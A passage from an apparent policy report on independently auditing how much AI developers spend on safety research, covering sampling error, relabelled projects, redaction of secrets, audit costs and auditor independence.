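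Suppose the auditors checked 60 dollars drawn at random from the developer's $360 million and found that 12 of them belonged to mislabelled projects. They would estimate that 20% of the spending was in the wrong category, which would reduce the total to $288 million, or 2.9% of the budget. With a sample that small, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the true total would probably be between $252 million and $324 million. The sample would be large enough to show that the company overstated its research spending, but not exactly by how much.

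### Could a company still relabel its work?

The easiest way for a company to meet a spending quota would be to relabel work it already does, like the developer in the earlier example that met a 10% quota by relabelling $70 million of existing work. An audit could reveal this by requiring the company to divide any increase in safety spending into new work and reclassified work, which the auditors would check against the previous year's list of projects. That developer could still report $100 million of safety research, but it would also have to report that $70 million of it was reclassified.

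This would not help in the first year, when there is no earlier list. The auditors would have to rely on old computing requests and team descriptions, most of which employees wrote before they had any reason to disguise the work.

New projects with misleading names are harder to catch. A team could design a study of why a model makes reasoning mistakes, call it interpretability and use the results mainly to improve the model's scores. The staff might sincerely disagree about its purpose. The auditors should then publish the disputed amount along with the company's figure. If $50 million of the $360 million were in dispute, readers would know that the share was between 3.1% and 3.6%, a range narrow enough for most purposes.

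Companies would also have less reason to relabel other work as qualifying research if the audit came without a spending minimum. A company that exaggerated would gain some good publicity and risk an embarrassing correction, but it wouldn't have the added incentive of avoiding a requirement to move hundreds of millions of dollars. It would therefore make sense to run the audit for a few years before adding a minimum.

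### Protecting secrets

The auditors would need to see every project, but the public would not. A company could publish the totals, a short description of most projects and one combined figure for those too sensitive to describe. That figure would include work like the December cryptography findings, and the auditors would confirm that the work existed and was too sensitive to describe.

Some companies may not want rivals to know their total research budget. They could instead publish the percentage of it spent on safety, along with an index of safety spending that starts at 100 in the first year. If the index rose to 150 while the percentage fell from 3.6% to 3%, readers would know that safety spending had grown but other research spending had grown faster.

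The company should be able to remove technical details from the auditors' report, but not the totals, the error rate or the auditors' opinion. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence is a good model for handling other redactions. The auditors should also have the right to describe in general terms what employees told them, without the company's permission, as long as they protect the employees' identities and any technical secrets.

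### What it would cost

METR's study ran for eleven weeks and took about 27 person-weeks of work. At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, including overheads, the work cost roughly $210,000. An audit of spending would also need accountants, so suppose it took three times as much work and cost about $630,000. The hypothetical developer would pay less than 0.01% of its research budget for the audit.

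Record-keeping inside the company could cost far more than the auditors. If all 2,000 research staff spent an hour a month recording which projects they had worked on, that would take 24,000 hours a year, or the time of about 12 full-time people. At the developer's average of $1 million per researcher, this would cost $12 million, nearly twenty times as much as the auditors. The company could avoid most of this cost by having project leaders choose a category once, when they request staff and computing power. If they spent four hours on this for each of 500 projects, the cost would fall to about $1 million.

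Even the smaller sums would be too much for some companies. A start-up with a $20 million annual AI research budget would spend about 3% of it on a $630,000 audit, and some of that money would probably come out of the research. Small developers could instead publish the same table without an audit, and face a full check only if they grew or someone produced good evidence that their figures were false.

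The company should not choose its auditor and pay it directly, since an auditor that wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Until a law requires this, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could voluntarily try the spending audit on a single quarter, which would be long enough to find out whether auditors can match their computing logs to projects. All four have already taken part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
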